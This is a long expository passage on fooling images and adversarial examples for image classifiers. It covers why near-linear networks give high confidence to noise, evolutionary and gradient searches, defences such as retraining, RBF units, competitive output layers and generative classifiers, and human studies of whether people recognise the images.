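### Many small effects

The elephant's margin was so large because it was a linear function of weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are nearly linear too. Their paper appeared in the same month as Nguyen and colleagues' paper and is mainly about adversarial examples, which are real pictures with tiny changes that cause a misclassification.

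A linear model's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction that its weight favours, the score rises by

ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. With weights of 0.05, moving 784 values by 0.01 each raises the score by 0.39. Moving 196,608 values by the same amount raises it by 98. Each change is too small to see, but together they can outweigh everything else in the picture.

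Deep networks consist largely of linear parts, which make them easier to train, although the networks are not linear overall. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the activation function in Caffe's LeNet, is linear on either side of zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a picture of a 4 along one direction in pixel space and plotted a maxout network's ten scores. The plotted lines had long straight segments, and the predictions became extreme as the picture moved further from real digits.

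*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the premise of exact linearity. It reports that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that adversarial directions cross significantly more pieces than random directions. However, in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues found that a linear approximation predicted the damage from small changes well. An evolutionary search depends even less on linearity, because it runs the real network on every mutated image. It only requires that a fair share of small mutations raise the margin by a useful amount, whichever linear piece the image is in.

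### Tests on random noise

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the linear explanation to what they call rubbish class examples, inputs that belong to none of the classes. They drew every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class more than 50% confidence. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

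| Classifier | Noise images | Errors | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax, MNIST | 10,000 | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per digit, MNIST | 10,000 | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (no hidden layers), MNIST | 10,000 | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Softmax regression is linear up to the softmax, so the effect does not require a deep network. A network of local units, which respond only near particular points, made no errors.

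However, these inputs were not valid images, because half of their values were negative and only about a third lay between 0 and 1. A typical noise input was as far from a black image as an all-white image is. If confidence grows with distance, this choice of noise favours high confidence.

Hein and colleagues used noise images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They shuffled the pixels of training images or drew values uniformly at random, then blurred the result and stretched its contrast. Their version of LeNet averaged 46.3% top confidence on this noise and 99.1% on real digits. Three other networks, each trained on a different collection of colour photographs, averaged 61% to 83% on noise. They then used the gradient to change each pixel by up to 0.3, and the average rose to 100.0% for all four networks. On MNIST, a confidence threshold separated the original noise from digits almost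 perfectly. After the optimisation, LeNet's confidence was nearly always higher on the noise than on the digits.

Hein and colleagues' figures are for blurred noise, which is not quite the same as static, but they suggest that LeNet's confidence in the static used in 2014 was moderate before evolution began. They also suggest that selection produced most of the rise to 99.99%, and that high-confidence images lie close to ordinary noise.

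Random noise is rarely misclassified into every class. The maxout network trained on MNIST classified 45.3% of the noise images it got wrong as 5 and none as 8. On CIFAR-10, almost half of the errors were classified as frogs, and five of the ten classes never appeared. To reach a chosen class, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the noise by one step along the gradient of that class's confidence. On CIFAR-10, this succeeded every time for frogs and trucks, 24.7% of the time for airplanes, and 75.3% of the time on average.

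They concluded that the evolutionary algorithms of Nguyen and colleagues were "overkill (or perhaps only needed on ImageNet)". The comparison is rather generous to their method, given that it needs access to the network's weights and they counted 50% confidence as a success. Their qualification about ImageNet was sensible because, as they warned, a step towards one class is more likely to raise the network's confidence in another by accident when there are more classes.

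### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein and colleagues turned the link between distance and confidence into a theorem about ReLU networks. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores have the form f(z) = Vz + a, where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a list of constants. The theorem assumes that no region's V has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and any ε > 0, there is a scale factor α and a class k such that

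P(k) ≥ 1 − ε at the input αx

and the confidence in k approaches 1 as α grows. The proof has four steps:

1. Each ReLU is either on or off. Fixing the state of every unit makes the whole network linear plus a constant, and the inputs that produce those states form a convex region with flat sides.
2. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight line. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot return to it, and there are finitely many regions, so the line eventually stays in one of them for good.
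3. In that last region, the score of class j is α(v_j · x) + a_j, where v_j is the row of V for class j. The class k with the largest v_k · x has a margin over class j of α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j), which grows without limit.
4. The softmax formula turns an unlimited margin into a confidence that approaches 1. This could fail only if two classes tied for the largest v · x, which happens for a negligible set of inputs.

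Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to make networks less confident, but it does not help here because the margin still grows without limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead changes the architecture by adding an extra class of a special form, and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data.

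The theorem does not directly explain the noise-like images of 2014, because it needs unbounded pixel values and, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, real pixels range only from black to white. It also guarantees high confidence only for whichever class the direction leads to, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found an image for every digit.

Experiments suggest that scaling up noise often produces high confidence even when pixel values are kept within the valid range. Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise by increasing factors until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST and between 8.1 and 28.1 for the other three datasets. When they clipped the scaled images back to the valid range, the networks still classified at least 98.7% of them with over 95% confidence on every dataset. But uniform noise multiplied by 28 and then clipped is almost entirely white,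 so some of these images no longer looked much like static.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes starting from random noise and following the gradient while keeping every pixel in the valid range. This produced unrecognisable images with about 99.99% confidence for every class of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Later researchers also proved that fooling images exist within the limits when only a few pixels are altered.

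### A worked example

A small linear model shows how random mutation can find such images without access to the weights. Suppose there are ten classes and the nine rivals always have equal scores. The margin needed for 99.99% confidence is

ln(9 × 9,999) ≈ 11.4

Suppose an image has 784 pixels with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the margin is a weighted sum of those values. Half of the weights are +0.05 and half are −0.05. The margin is largest, at 392 × 0.05 = 19.6, when every pixel with a positive weight is white and every other pixel is black.

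In uniform static, the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The margin averages 0, and its standard deviation is

0.05 × √(784/12) ≈ 0.40

A margin of 11.4 is 28 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of drawing such an image at random is less than 1 in 10^190.

Now let a mutation change 78 pixels, with a root-mean-square step of 0.08, roughly as in the MNIST experiment. The effects on the margin again largely cancel, leaving a typical change of

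0.05 × 0.08 × √78 ≈ 0.035

About half of these changes raise the margin, by about 0.03 on average. Confidence rises whenever the margin does, so a hill climber keeps only the children with a higher margin. Ignoring the pixel limits, it needs about 400 accepted changes, or about 800 queries, to reach a margin of 11.4. If it kept all 800 children, the margin would typically end up only about 1 away from where it started.

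The limits on pixel values slow progress, because a pixel that is already white can only stay the same or get darker. Success is still possible in this example because 11.4 is only 58% of the maximum. The average pixel has to move 0.29 in the direction given by the sign of its weight.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) prove in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that, to switch the label of a linear classifier with two classes, random noise must be larger than the best-chosen change by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of pixels. They also tested a linear classifier that separated 4s from 5s, using images of real digits scaled to a length of 1. It changed its answer after a chosen change of length 0.08 on average, but tolerated random noise of length 0.97. Hill climbing can still reach high confidence with random changes because it accumulates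 the small part of each one that raises the classifier's confidence.

The weights in the example are invented, but two results suggest that LeNet's confidence is easier to raise than in the example. Gupta and colleagues started with a black image, changed one pixel at a time, and reached 99.68% confidence after altering about 165 pixels. If the other classes had equal scores and the target class's starting margin over them was about zero, each altered pixel added 0.05 to that margin on average. The weights would then be about 0.1, because the new pixel values were random and mostly well below white.

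The runs by Nguyen and colleagues support the same conclusion. They took fewer than 50 generations, and a line of descent gains at most one mutation per generation, so each accepted mutation must have added at least 0.23, about eight times as much as in the example. Choosing the best of some 20 children in each generation would account for roughly a factor of two. The remaining difference suggests that LeNet's scores respond a few times more strongly to pixel changes than the example's do.

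### Why the images look like static

The starting image is static, and hill climbing removes little of the noise. In a typical accepted child in the example, about 56% of the pixel movement raises the margin and 44% lowers it. Selection acts on the whole image at once, so it keeps the harmful movement along with the helpful. After 400 accepted changes, each pixel has changed about 40 times. Without limits, its random movement would amount to about 0.5, more than the 0.29 it has moved in the useful direction.

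Neither the mutation nor the fitness function links neighbouring pixels. In a stroke, dozens of adjacent pixels are bright and the pixels around them are dark. If an image with a stroke and an image without one have the same margin, selection does not favour the one with the stroke.

Static images with high margins also vastly outnumber clean digits. With 256 grey levels, about 10^1690 images in the example have a margin of at least 11.4. Suppose that clean digits can vary in 20 independent ways, each with 256 settings, and that every pixel can take any of 20 grey levels without spoiling the digit. These generous assumptions give about 10^1068 clean digits. Even if all of them had high margins, they would be a vanishingly small share of the high-margin images, and a search with no preference for strokes would practically never find one.

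This argument depends on how the weights are arranged. In the finished example, pixels with positive weights average 0.79 and the others average 0.21. If the positive weights formed the shape of a 3, the image would show a bright, noisy 3. Simple linear classifiers can have such weights. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained one to separate 3s from 7s, and its weights resembled the average 3 minus the average 7.

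The static evolved on LeNet does not look like a digit, so the pixel effects that the search exploited probably do not form one. However, a 3, a 4 and a 7 are almost identifiable in one set of gradient images in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*. Following the gradient moves every pixel in a useful direction at once, without mutation's random changes, so any faint pattern in the network's response is more likely to show.

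The same reasoning explains why CPPN images look so different from the noise-like ones yet fool the same networks. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the geometric structure of CPPN images to the search procedure, since plain noise can also cause false positives. The encoding largely determines which of the many high-confidence images the search finds.

### Do more pixels make fooling easier?

Evolution did far worse at fooling AlexNet than LeNet, although AlexNet's images have about 250 times as many pixel values. The linear argument seems to imply the opposite, because the product ε × m × n grows with the number of pixel values.

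Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that networks usually start training with weights that shrink in proportion to 1/√d as images grow, which keeps signals at a steady strength. The effect of a coordinated change then grows as √d, instead of d as in the simple prediction, which assumes that the weights stay the same size. The researchers prove this for common architectures at the start of training. In their experiments, the dependence on image size persisted after training but weakened when they penalised large gradients.

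Tanay and Griffin reject the prediction altogether, because as images get larger, the ordinary score grows in proportion to the change in it. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s to 200 by 200 pixels and trained one linear classifier on the original digits and another on the enlarged ones. Both had an error rate of 2.7%, and both misclassified 99% of the digits after a change of about 0.16 per pixel. But enlarging a digit adds pixels and almost no detail, so this is limited evidence about deep networks trained on photographs.

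In a more relevant test, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained separate networks at each size. They then used gradients to find the smallest change that caused an error. Between the smallest and largest pictures, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and over 20 on another. Under a strict square-root rule, it would have fallen by a factor of 39. Forcing a particular wrong label also became easier. The researchers leave open whether the data's geometry or the networks' architecture is the cause.

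For gradient attacks on real pictures, then, the prediction is broadly right. Random mutation is different because it does not coordinate its changes. Suppose the worked example had 196,608 values and its weights shrank from 0.05 to about 0.003, as the 1/√d rule implies. A mutation of 10% of the values would change 19,661 of them, and the typical effect on the margin would be

0.003 × 0.08 × √19,661 ≈ 0.035

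This is the same as before, because the extra values exactly offset the smaller weights. The largest possible margin rises from 19.6 to about 310, so images with larger margins exist, but each accepted mutation brings the search no closer to them than it did on the small image. Extra pixels make fooling the classifier easier for methods that can push every pixel in the right direction at once, which evolution cannot do.

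Even so, the example overestimates the confidence reached on ImageNet. With 8,000 queries per class and the mutation rate that Nguyen and colleagues used, it gives a margin of about 19, enough for 99.99% confidence against 999 equal rivals. The median confidence in the real experiment corresponds to a margin of only 5.6. The example leaves out the averaging over ten crops and, probably more important, the competition between similar classes.

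The ImageNet result therefore refutes only the broad claim that more pixels help any search. The claim that AlexNet gives high confidence to images far from its training data still stands, since Nguyen and colleagues reached 99.99% confidence on the same network by following the gradient. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of image size, because the two experiments differed in many other ways. Evolving static on networks that differ only in input resolution would be a cleaner test. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained suitable networks, but they attacked them with gradients and started from real pictures.

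## Retraining and other types of classifier, 2014 to 2020

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's confidence low on images far from the training data. One remedy is to add fooling images to the training data as a separate class. Another is to design the classifier so that its confidence falls as images get farther from the training data. Researchers had tried both by 2020, but mostly with CPPN images, gradients or small changes to real digits, so much of the evidence is only indirectly relevant to noise-like images.

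*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* describes two acceptable outcomes when a search starts from noise and tries to raise a classifier's confidence in a class. Either the confidence stays low, or the noise comes to resemble a real example of that class.

### Retraining with an extra class

Nguyen and colleagues tested the first remedy in 2014. They evolved CPPN images that fooled a network, added them to the training data as a new "fooling images" class, and trained a second network on the enlarged dataset. They then evolved new images against the second network, and on MNIST they repeated the cycle many times. The extra class gives the network a "none of these" option, but the network learns what belongs in that class only from its training examples.

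Half of the added images came from the last generation of a run and half from the first. On MNIST, the first 6,000 images came from 300 runs and were about as many as the training set had of each digit. Every later round added 1,000. The training set for the fifteenth network, counting the original LeNet as the first, had 79,000 images, including 19,000 fooling images.

Retraining did not protect LeNet. The median confidence for evolved images was 99.99% with the original network and 99.15% with the fifteenth. It dropped to 72.52% with the fourth network and 76.13% with the seventh, but both times it rose back above 97% in the next round. The later networks were trained on more evolved images but were not the hardest to fool. Adding the extra class barely reduced accuracy on real digits, where the error rate stayed between 0.83% and 1.01%.

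AlexNet benefited much more from retraining. Its new class contained 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as an ordinary ImageNet class, and the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The error rate on the original validation photographs remained 42.6%. Retraining without this imbalance did not prevent fooling, though a similar imbalance did not help LeNet.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. This is plausible, since a few smooth bars look more like a pen stroke than a photograph. But they report only one round of retraining for AlexNet, which took about ten days on a graphics processor. LeNet's median fell in some rounds and then rose again, so a single round is weak evidence of lasting protection.

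They also tested the retrained AlexNet on 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder. The network put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had never trained on pictures like them. It had apparently learned to detect the style of CPPN images, whether or not they were recognisable.

It is hard to predict how well retraining would work against static. Static has a distinctive style, because its neighbouring pixels are unrelated, and a convolutional filter could easily detect this by comparing them. But evolution kept producing images that LeNet's extra class did not cover, and there are vastly more static images than any training set could include. The 2014 tests cannot settle the question, and Gupta and colleagues returned to it in 2025 with their own retraining test.

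### Fooling several networks at once

A defender could also run several networks and trust a label only if they agree. Images evolved on one network often fail on another. Two copies of AlexNet with different starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the CPPN images evolved on either one, but both were at least 99% confident on only 6.1% of the images. Agreement was rarer between different architectures, though still well above the roughly 0.1% expected from guessing. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, a deeper ImageNet network, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet.

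These figures suggest that an ensemble would stop most images evolved on a single network. But an attacker can evolve images against the whole ensemble, and Nguyen and colleagues tried this with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image that averaged at least 90% confidence across the three networks. An image can average 90% only if every network gives it at least 70%, so each of these images fooled all three. The encoding was probably a CPPN, as in the accompanying experiments.

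Hitaj, Hitaj and colleagues (2020), in *Capture the Bot*, tested evolved noise images on several networks. They wanted images for a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. The user has to pick out real photographs of an object such as theatre curtains, and the fooling images are decoys for programs that use a classifier.

Hitaj and colleagues found that the direct encoding failed to produce fooling images for some of the target classes, and that simple processing such as resizing or blurring stopped the images it did produce from working. They do not give success rates or the number of queries, so it is unclear how thorough the search was. They also used gradients to make noise-like images. These fooled most of the targeted networks with over 99% confidence, but they did not transfer easily to other networks, and they stopped working when enlarged from 224 to 299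 pixels a side.

The linear example in the previous section suggests why blurring is so damaging. In that example, evolution moved the average pixel by 0.29 in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which produced a margin of 11.4. If a blur replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 by 3 block, and positive and negative weights are scattered at random, the neighbours' contributions cancel on average and only a ninth of the useful movement remains. The margin falls to about 1.3 and the confidence from 99.99% to 28%. A CPPN image made of broad bands would hardly change under the same blur.

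Hitaj and colleagues therefore used CPPNs for the main test. They evolved images to fool five of six ImageNet networks and tested the images on the sixth, leaving out each network in turn. On average, the 1,200 images fooled the left-out network about 70% of the time with over 95% confidence. The evolutionary search did not limit how far the images could be from real pictures, but its result is evidence about regular patterns, and the result for static was closer to the opposite.

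### Radial basis functions and Gaussian kernels

An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x, which keeps growing as x moves in the direction of w. A radial basis function (RBF) unit responds to closeness instead. In the common Gaussian version, its output is

φ(x) = exp(−γ‖x − c‖²)

where c is a stored point called the centre, ‖x − c‖ is the distance to it in pixel space, and γ sets how quickly the response fades. The response is 1 at the centre and falls in every direction. Suppose it is 0.5 at some distance d. At k times that distance it is 0.5 to the power k², or about 0.06 at 2d, 0.002 at 3d and 0.000015 at 4d.

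An RBF network has one layer of these units, and each class's score is a weighted sum of their responses, usually plus a constant. The responses are practically zero far from every centre, so only the constants remain. If these are similar, no class scores much higher than the others. Random pixel changes hardly affect the scores there, so a hill climber finds almost no improvements to select. The image must approach a centre to score well, and if the centres look like digits, the image will start to look like a digit too.

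A support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel has much the same structure, but its centres are training images. Other kernels are not local. A linear kernel multiplies the input by a training image, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. A polynomial kernel scales that sum, adds a constant and raises the result to a power.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise did not fool a network of local units, but they did not optimise the noise against the network, so a search might still find noise that fools it.

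Vidnerová and Neruda (2016), in *Vulnerability of machine learning models to adversarial examples*, did use evolution, but they were looking for something else. They took nine training digits and tried to make each classifier label a similar image as zero. Every run had a population of 50 images and lasted 10,000 generations. Random changes to pixel values supplied mutations, and the algorithm also combined parts of two parent images. The fitness was

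−½ ‖I − T‖ − ½ ‖f(I) − z‖

where I is the evolved image, T is the given digit, f(I) is the classifier's list of ten outputs, and z is the desired list, with 1 for zero and 0 for every other digit.

The first term makes the test very different from the search for static, because the algorithm would select against the kind of image that fooled LeNet. If the outputs are confidences, the second distance can be at most √2, or about 1.41, so the unchanged digit has a fitness of at least −0.71. An image more than 1.41 away from the digit has a fitness below −0.71 even if the classifier is completely certain that it is a zero. With pixel values between 0 and 1, uniform static is typically at least 8 away from any given digit, so its fitness would be about −4 or lower.

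| Classifier | Accuracy on test digits | Digits for which the search succeeded (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99% | 9 |
| Fully connected ReLU network | 98% | 9 |
| SVM, sigmoid kernel | 88% | 9 |
| SVM, polynomial kernel of degree 2 | 98% | 7 |
| SVM, polynomial kernel of degree 4 | 98% | 4 |
| SVM, linear kernel | 94% | 0 |
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | 98% | 0 |
| RBF network | 96% | 0 |

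The search also succeeded every time against an ensemble of ten fully connected networks. Vidnerová and Neruda conclude that local units protect a classifier. Their results for the linear SVM do not fit this explanation well, because a linear kernel is not local and yet the search never succeeded against it. The search probably failed because the change needed to turn a digit into a "zero" incurred too large a penalty. This failure is weak evidence about how the SVM would classify images far from real digits. Random noise often fooled softmax regression, which is also linear.

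A failed search for an image that fools a classifier does not prove that none exists. The RBF network, the Gaussian SVM and the linear SVM sometimes misclassified images evolved against other models. These images were quite noisy, but Vidnerová and Neruda judged that a person would still classify them correctly.

Their follow-up, *Vulnerability of classifiers to evolutionary generated adversarial examples* (2020), extended the work to photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, again searching for small changes to existing images. It reports that models with local units, especially RBF networks, were less vulnerable, though the search could fool them in some cases.

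For static, the best support for local units comes from the formula and the test on unoptimised noise. Both models with local units were less accurate than the convolutional network on MNIST, the Gaussian SVM by about one percentage point and the RBF network by about three.

### The competitive overcomplete output layer

In *Fitted Learning*, Kardan and Stanley (2016) changed only the last layer of an ordinary network. They considered it naive to add an extra class for unfamiliar images, because a suitable set of examples would have to be far larger than the other classes and would require knowledge of how the real data arise. Their alternative, the competitive overcomplete output layer (COOL), gives each class several output units and requires them to agree.

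With ω units per class, the softmax runs over all the units of all the classes, so their outputs add up to 1. During training, each unit of the correct class has a target of 1/ω and every other unit has a target of 0. When the network classifies a new image, the confidence in a class is the product of its units' outputs, multiplied by ω^ω so that perfect agreement gives 1:

confidence = ω^ω × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_ω

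Suppose there are two units per class, and the two units for the digit 3 together receive all of the softmax output. An ordinary network would then be 100% confident in 3. With the new layer, the confidence is 4 × p₁ × p₂:

| First unit | Second unit | Confidence in 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 96% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4% |

To reach 99%, both outputs must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so the two units' scores before the softmax can differ by at most 0.2.

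Training pushes the units towards agreement only on the training images. They start with different weights, and because their outputs add up to a fixed total, one unit's output can rise only if others fall. Kardan and Stanley argue that this competition keeps the units from becoming identical, so they should disagree about images far from the training data. The linear argument supports the same conclusion. If two units' scores are nearly linear functions of the pixels, any difference in their weights creates a gap between the scores that tends to widen with distance from the real digits, even if it is close to zero on every one of them.

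To test this, they trained two convolutional networks on MNIST, one with an ordinary output layer and one with ten output units per digit. The attack started from an image of uniform noise, which a separate single-layer network transformed into a new image that could differ from the noise by any amount. The attack used gradient descent, not evolution, to adjust this single-layer network until the target classifier was more than 99% confident in the chosen digit. A trial failed if this took more than 10,000 updates.

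In 20 trials per digit, the attack fooled the ordinary network every time and the COOL network 47% of the time. It never succeeded against the COOL network for the digit 1. Fooling the ordinary network took fewer than 13 updates on average, while fooling the COOL network took more than 5,000. Before any optimisation, the ordinary network confidently classified more than 60% of the noise images as 8, which the COOL network never did. The COOL network was no less accurate, at 99.18% compared with 99.14% for the ordinary network.

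The 99% threshold was stricter for the COOL network. If a digit's ten units share 99% of the softmax output equally, the product rule gives a confidence of 0.99^10, or about 90%. To reach 99% confidence, the units must share about 99.9% of the output almost equally. An ordinary ten-class network goes from 99% to 99.9% confidence when its margin rises from 6.8 to 9.1, so the stricter threshold alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 13 updates and 5,000.

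One could also object that the attack worked on the errors of the individual units instead of the final product. This should matter little if it used the same equal targets as in training. The cross-entropy loss is then −(1/ω) Σ ln p, summed over the class's units. This equals −1/ω times the logarithm of that product, so reducing the loss raises the product.

Even so, images classified with over 99% confidence existed for nine of the ten digits, and the printed examples do not look like real digits. A longer search might turn some of the remaining failures into successes, while a search without access to the weights might succeed less often.

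An independent re-implementation from around 2017, *The Competitive Overcomplete Output Layer*, found that the protection depends heavily on the settings. With settings chosen for accuracy, the ten digits' scores for random inputs added up to more than 0.995 on average. This means that the units for each digit gave similar outputs, though not that any one digit had high confidence. Spreading the output layer's initial weights ten times as widely reduced the total to about 0.350, while accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.42% to 99.06%.

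The re-implementation combined the units with a geometric mean, which penalises disagreement less. In the two-unit example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give 60% instead of 36%. But either rule would fail if the units agreed almost perfectly on noise. According to the page, fooling images for these networks take more steps to find but certainly still exist.

Kardan and Stanley did not run the fooling test on photographs, but a related experiment suggests that the new layer may help less with them. They trained five networks on two classes each and merged them, so for each test image, four of the five networks had never seen its class and had to give the image low scores. On MNIST, the new layer raised the merged accuracy from 79.4% to 87.6%. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on the test images was 47.1%, compared with 48.6% for the ordinary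 networks.

### Dense associative memories

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, ran a test closer to the search for static. Their classifier stores 2,000 learned patterns, called memories, and compares each image with all of them. The match m between an image and a memory is mainly the sum, over all pixels, of the image's value times the memory's value. The network then applies the function

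F(u) = uⁿ if u ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

to the match, once with the memory's weight a for a class added and once with it subtracted. The difference is the memory's vote for that class. When a is small compared with m, it is approximately

F(m + a) − F(m − a) ≈ 2n a mⁿ⁻¹

For n = 2, a memory's vote is proportional to its match, m, when m is positive and practically zero when m is negative, as in a ReLU. Many memories contribute, and each represents a feature that several digits share. As n grows, the best matches dominate. A memory with a match of 10 has 1.25 times as much influence as one with a match of 8 when n = 2, and about 650 times as much when n = 30. With a large n, memories tend to become prototypes, which look like whole digits.

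Static is unlikely to match any prototype well, and when n = 30, a match half as strong as usual has about two billionths of the usual influence. Every class's output therefore stays close to zero, and no class stands out. Unlike an RBF unit, a memory responds to overlap instead of distance, so its response would grow without limit if pixel values did. Pixel values, however, are limited to the range from black to white.

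Krotov and Hopfield trained networks on MNIST with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30. Their search followed the gradient towards each digit instead of using evolution, but it also started from random Gaussian noise and set no limit on how far the image could move. It ran until the image stopped changing. With n = 2 and n = 3, it ended in speckled patterns that people could not recognise. With n = 20 and n = 30, it produced plausible handwritten digits, which are the second acceptable outcome in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*.

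They also tested the networks on each other's images, using 1,000 from each. The n = 2 network classified its own noise-like images with 98.5% confidence, almost the maximum on the scale they chose, and the n = 3 network also classified these images with high confidence. The n = 20 and n = 30 networks had about 10% confidence in them, the same as a random guess among ten digits. All the other networks classified the n = 30 network's images, which looked like digits, with high confidence.

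Those digits may have looked clean partly because the search followed the gradient. The gradient is a weighted sum of the memories, and with a large n the best-matching prototype dominates it, so each step adds a faint copy of a digit to the image. Random mutation would also raise the match with a prototype, but it would leave much of the starting noise in place. An evolved image would therefore probably be a noisy digit, though Krotov and Hopfield did not test this.

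Within this family, the error rate rose only slightly, from 1.44% for n = 3 to 1.80% for n = 30, compared with 0.94% for LeNet. Krotov and Hopfield suggest running a large-n network alongside a more accurate one and rejecting any input that the large-n network classifies with low confidence. Static evolved to fool only the accurate network would then probably be rejected.

These were fully connected networks on a simple dataset, and the researchers left convolutional versions to future work. They also tried replacing the ReLUs in ordinary deep networks with higher powers. This helped against fooling, but less than the full design did, so the steeper response only partly explains the design's resistance. Vidnerová and Neruda's experiment showed a similar pattern with polynomial SVMs. Their search succeeded less often with degree 4 than with degree 2, although it was looking for images close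 to real digits.

### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier models what the images of each class look like and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x|y) is the probability that class y would produce the image x, p(y) is how common the class is, and p(x) is the overall probability of the image. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma point out in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2019) that this formula is a softmax in which each class's score is log p(x, y).

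Because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, it can assign high confidence to static even when every score is very low. Suppose a model gives a static image a log probability of −5,000 for the digit 3 and −5,020 for each of the others. All ten values may be far below those of any real digit, but the margin is 20 and the confidence in 3 is over 99.999%. Modelling the images does not by itself prevent confident labels for static; the classifier must also check p(x), the overall probability of the image, and reject images that are too improbable.

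Li and colleagues add such a check. They measure −log p(x) on the training images and reject a new image if its value exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations. Static should fail this check if the model of p(x) is accurate. Some real images fail too, and in the experiments they set the threshold to reject 5% of the clean training images. Because generative models can miss outliers, Li and colleagues also suggest a second threshold to reject images with suspiciously high probability.

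Their gradient attacks make small changes to real test images, so they are neither evolutionary nor searches from noise. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* reports that many of the altered digits that fooled its generative classifier were meaningful to people. That would be encouraging if it also held for searches that start from noise.

Generative classifiers had a modest accuracy problem on MNIST and a serious one on photographs. The method in *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017), which compares a test image with images its generative models can produce, was 97.81% accurate on MNIST, with more than twice LeNet's error rate. Li and colleagues' classifiers exceeded 98% on MNIST, but on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, two of their fully generative versions stayed below 50%, and a much deeper generative model reached 72.4%. They therefore used only two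 classes for their main test on photographs, airplanes and frogs, on which the generative classifiers were over 90% accurate.

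## What people see in the static, 2019 to 2020

Nguyen and colleagues called their fooling images unrecognisable without testing this on anyone else. The word is also ambiguous, because someone who cannot name an image's class without hints may still pick it from a short list more often than chance. Even a person who picks correctly may be relying on something other than what the network responds to.

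Nguyen and colleagues worded their 2014 claim fairly carefully. They wrote that it is possible to produce images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", which is true as long as some such images exist. According to Firestone's review of the 2020 paper by Dujmović and colleagues, Nguyen later wrote to Zhou and Firestone that the phrase "might have been an overstatement".

### A matching test with eight images

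Only one of the eight experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) used static, in the form of eight images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. None of the experiments used the static that LeNet classified as digits.

Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people online, told them about a machine that looks at pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess those answers. All eight static images stayed on the screen for eight trials. On each trial, a label such as "robin" appeared beside five photographs of robins, and the person clicked the static image that best fitted the label. Random clicking would be right 12.5% of the time. Zhou and Firestone excluded people who did not finish or whose median response took less than a second, leaving 167 participants.

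Of the participants, 81% agreed with AlexNet more often than chance. For each of the eight images, people chose AlexNet's label more than 12.5% of the time, the rate expected by chance, and for six of them it was the most popular answer.

The images evidently gave people some visual cues. Zhou and Firestone mention that close inspection reveals a small "object" in each image, often near the centre. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post that reworks their public data, calls these objects "quite pronounced". The averaging over crops in 2014 may explain their position, because pixels near the corners appeared in fewer crops, so selection acted more strongly on the middle.

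### What the 81% measures

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the share of people above chance says little about how often people agree with a network. They calculated the average rate of agreement for all eight experiments:

| Images | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
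| Static | 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| CPPN images, with a random second label | 2 labels | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| CPPN images, with AlexNet's second choice | 2 labels | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| CPPN images, guessing the machine's label | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| CPPN images, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
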